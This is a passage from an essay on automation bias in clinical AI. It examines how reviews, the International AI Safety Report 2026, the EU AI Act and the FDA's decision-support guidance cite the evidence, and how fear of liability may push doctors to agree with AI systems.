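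The 26% figure comes from her meta-analysis of four older experiments. The 2014 article reports her own experiment with 26 general practitioners, which did not produce the 26% figure, though the article may mention it as background. Patient Safety Solutions gives the experiment's real results in the next paragraph without commenting on the mismatch.

The missing details matter more than the wrong reference. Readers of either summary would not learn that the 26% is a relative increase, from 42% to 54%, or that the cases were unusually hard and mostly involved electrocardiograms.

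"Of the time" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to all cases or only to those with wrong advice. Goddard's range refers to all cases. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians who lost right answers in 6–11% of all cases would lose 60 to 110, more than the number of cases with wrong advice. If the range covered only the cases with wrong advice, they would lose three to six. A tool that errs in less than 6% of cases therefore could not produce Goddard's rate through wrong advice alone. Two of the four studies behind the range tested online searches, not advice.

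Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, cite a single study rather than the range. They write that in 6% of cases clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions to follow a diagnostic program's wrong advice. Judging by the reference list, they are citing Friedman and colleagues (1999), and the 6% figure is correct. But the review mentions only this harm. In the same study, 12% of answers went from wrong to right, so the programs helped on balance.

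Baroudi and colleagues also suggest ways to prevent automation bias, starting with making users aware of the AI system's reasoning. They appear to cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) for this, but that study's results suggest that explanations can increase over-reliance.

The most serious mistake is in *ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Nguyen, 2024), an editorial on medical students. It treats two percentage changes from the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues as error rates.

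| Alerts | Prescribing errors | Change from no alerts | Error rate according to Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | | |
| Correct | 132 | 58.8% fewer | 58.8% |
| Wrong | 597 | 86.6% more | 86.6% |

The editorial reports an error rate of more than half with accurate alerts and a rate about one and a half times as high with inaccurate ones. In the experiment, accurate alerts prevented most errors, and students made more than four times as many errors with inaccurate alerts as with accurate ones. The editorial therefore obscures the benefit of a good tool and understates how much the error rate depends on the tool's accuracy.

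Nguyen also argues that medical students and residents are prone to automation bias partly because they grew up with digital technology. She cites the prescribing experiment and Goddard's 2014 article in this discussion. The prescribing experiment tested only students, so it cannot show whether older doctors would have done better. In Goddard's study, less experienced doctors changed their answers more often, but age made no clear difference. The two studies offer some evidence that inexperience is a cause, but none that growing up with computers is.

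Other retellings are more accurate. *Black Box Warning* correctly reports that clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and that 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. But it presents this as evidence of automation bias, which the study could not establish.

Lyell and Coiera warned in the abstract of their review that few studies had tested automation bias against a control condition, but writers who repeat the numbers rarely mention this.

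### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers of evidence on general-purpose AI, cites both systematic reviews in its discussion of automation bias but gives neither of Goddard's figures there. It cites Goddard's review, together with a 2000 paper by Skitka and colleagues, for the claim that people act on an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag.

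The report fairly summarizes omission and commission errors and specifies that the systems did not use AI. But it places the evidence in "settings such as aviation or task monitoring", although 31 of the 74 studies in Goddard's review came from health care. Readers could easily miss that researchers had studied the problem in medicine long before language models. For medical AI, the report cites newer work, including the experiments by Dratsch and Qazi.

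It cites Lyell and Coiera for the statement that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Their review mainly compared tasks, so it supports the claim about task better than the claims about interface and accountability.

Its figure for automation bias comes from an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both results fit the older explanations based on effort and trust, but the task was not clinical.

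The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the Polish colonoscopy study less carefully, stating that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6%. The detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms, so "6%" makes the fall sound much smaller than it was. The report also presents the fall as a loss of ability, which the study did not establish. It adds that research on such effects is at an early stage.

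The report's list of possible remedies includes making people more accountable and varying their tasks to keep them mentally engaged. Both ideas come from research on systems without AI. The report also mentions "reliance drills", which organisations could use to monitor whether staff rely too much on AI. It describes these remedies as proposals and warns that their usefulness depends heavily on context. Making people work without AI also removes some of its benefit, because they often delegate work to it for convenience.

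### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that the Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes continuing human oversight a condition of its use.

Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output and override it when necessary. These people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

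The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 names over-reliance but has no matching warning about under-reliance, which was the more common problem with red alerts in the Kenyan clinics.

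### American guidance on decision tools

In the United States, automation bias became part of a dispute over which decision tools the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate. If software counts as a medical device, the FDA can require its makers to show that it is safe and effective. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision tools from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

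- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software for computer-aided detection or for reading electrocardiograms fails the first condition, so it remains a device regardless of the FDA's view of automation bias. The dispute mainly affects programs that suggest diagnoses or advise on treatment.

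In 2022 the FDA interpreted the condition on recommendations narrowly. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, a legal summary, reports that the agency distinguished recommendations from a "specific output or directive". The FDA defined automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestion. It thought this might be more likely with a single answer than with a list of options, and it also considered whether the decision was urgent. A diagnostic program therefore had to offer several diagnoses to qualify for the exemption.

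In its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), the law firm Sidley objected to the FDA's reading of the condition on recommendations. It argued that Congress had exempted software that provides recommendations without requiring them to be unspecific, and could not have thought automation bias disqualified a tool. The objection is reasonable, but Congress did address reliance in the condition on independent review.

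Later experiments also gave little support to the preference for lists over single answers. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when shown a list of five than when shown a single diagnosis, though the comparison is rough. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a single recommendation helped physicians, but two or three options did not.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed the discussion of automation bias and urgency from the section on recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency moved automation bias to the section on independent review. It fits better there because the law mentions reliance in its own passage on independent review.

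In the latest version, issued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) still says that software that gives a "specific" output or directive does not meet the condition on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for devices, even though the software may legally be one.

In its new examples, the FDA still treats urgent predictions more strictly. It would not enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from information such as blood pressure and smoking, but it would for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor with less time has less opportunity to check the software's prediction, although there is little direct evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance.

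Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. According to Cooley, the only source the FDA cites for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which Cooley objects predates widespread smartphones. Goddard's experiment is more relevant to the guidance than that article because her simulated prescribing tool closely resembles the antibiotic software. The FDA could easily meet Cooley's objection by citing clinical experiments, but these would support only the general concern, not every distinction the agency draws between kinds of software.

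### Whether awareness and independent review work

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. The US FDA similarly expects exempt software to give professionals enough information to judge a recommendation for themselves. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the FDA's 2026 guidance as placing more emphasis on independent review and explainability to reduce automation bias.

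Awareness has limited support. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

The case for independent review is stronger in one respect, because people need other evidence to catch a tool's error. But access to evidence does not ensure that people use it well. Students in the prescribing experiment followed many false alerts even after opening the page that contradicted those alerts. Lyell and colleagues concluded that checking is essential, but acknowledged "limited success to date" in attempts to encourage it.

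Even expert reviewers can miss many errors. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study of radiotherapy meetings at which physicians review one another's treatment plans, where reviewers missed 45% of simulated errors. In another study they cite, a checklist increased error detection by 20%. With a checklist, a reviewer knows what to look at, which may be more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

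Explaining the tool's reasoning is a weaker remedy for over-reliance than the guidance might suggest. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the tool gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. A doctor can catch a wrong alert by checking a drug reference, but an explanation from the model that made the mistake may only repeat it in more detail. To review the tool's advice independently, doctors need the patient's data and a source other than the tool.

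*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that designers must keep the human in the workflow actively involved, not merely present. It also argues that institutions should maintain pathologists' skill in reading tissue, because people without that skill cannot oversee the software meaningfully. Under both sets of rules, a doctor can have the authority to overrule a system without the time or knowledge to do it well. The paper's proposals address that weakness, but they rest on ethical and practical arguments and have not been tested.

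### How fear of liability could encourage agreement

Doctors also have to consider what a court will think if they overrule an AI system and turn out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have tested this with mock juries. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two of their invented cases, in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI system had flagged. In one, the patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed, and 72.9% of the jurors sided with the plaintiff. In the other, the patient died of lung cancer, and 78.7% did so.

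In both cases, jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI system's finding differed from the radiologist's than when it matched. The percentages alone do not show how much the difference affected the verdicts, because many jurors might have blamed a radiologist for a missed cancer even if no AI had been used. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the system's error rate.

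In a related study by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 participants judged whether the radiologist had breached the duty of care. Nearly 75% found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference of some 22 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These judgments do not show that a second reading catches more abnormalities, and Bettelheim points out that doctors may not have time for one.

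These verdicts could push radiologists towards agreeing with AI. Suppose a system flags a spot on each of 100 patients' scans, and a radiologist correctly judges that each spot has a 95% chance of being harmless. If she orders further tests for all 100 patients, about 95 will have tests they did not need, but she will probably not face a lawsuit over them. If she clears all of them, she will miss about five cancers, and in each case the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury that the system flagged it. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives her a reason to order the tests, even if she would otherwise have thought the harm and cost too great.

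The radiologist has looked at the evidence and reached her own conclusion, but she follows the system to protect herself, not because she believes it. This is not automation bias in the usual sense, so teaching her about automation bias would not help, although the two look the same in a clinic's records.

The incentive may also apply when the system flags nothing. If jurors are more lenient towards a radiologist when the AI system made the same mistake, she has less legal reason to keep searching an unflagged scan. Fear of liability could then encourage omission errors as well as unnecessary tests.

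Liability also gives doctors some reason not to follow AI advice. Baroudi and colleagues note that physicians who receive AI recommendations outside the standard of care may face greater liability than those who receive none. Nguyen argues that a doctor who applies a system's wrong result is accountable for it. In the mock-jury cases that Bettelheim describes, the radiologist was wrong and the AI system was right, so the cases do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed bad advice. They are also only a rough guide to real trials, and there are few legal precedents.

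Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI systems, the health systems that adopt them, or regulators. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Europe's AI Act leaves open how to divide responsibility when people and AI reach a decision together.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could make doctors less afraid to overrule a system they think is wrong, but only if they also covered harm that results from overruling it. A law that protected only doctors who followed the system would give them another reason to agree with it. Protection from liability could also weaken personal accountability, which reduced automation bias in some flight simulations. The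 association also wants developers to disclose performance data. This would give juries information about error rates, which made Bernstein's mock jurors less inclined to rule against the radiologist.
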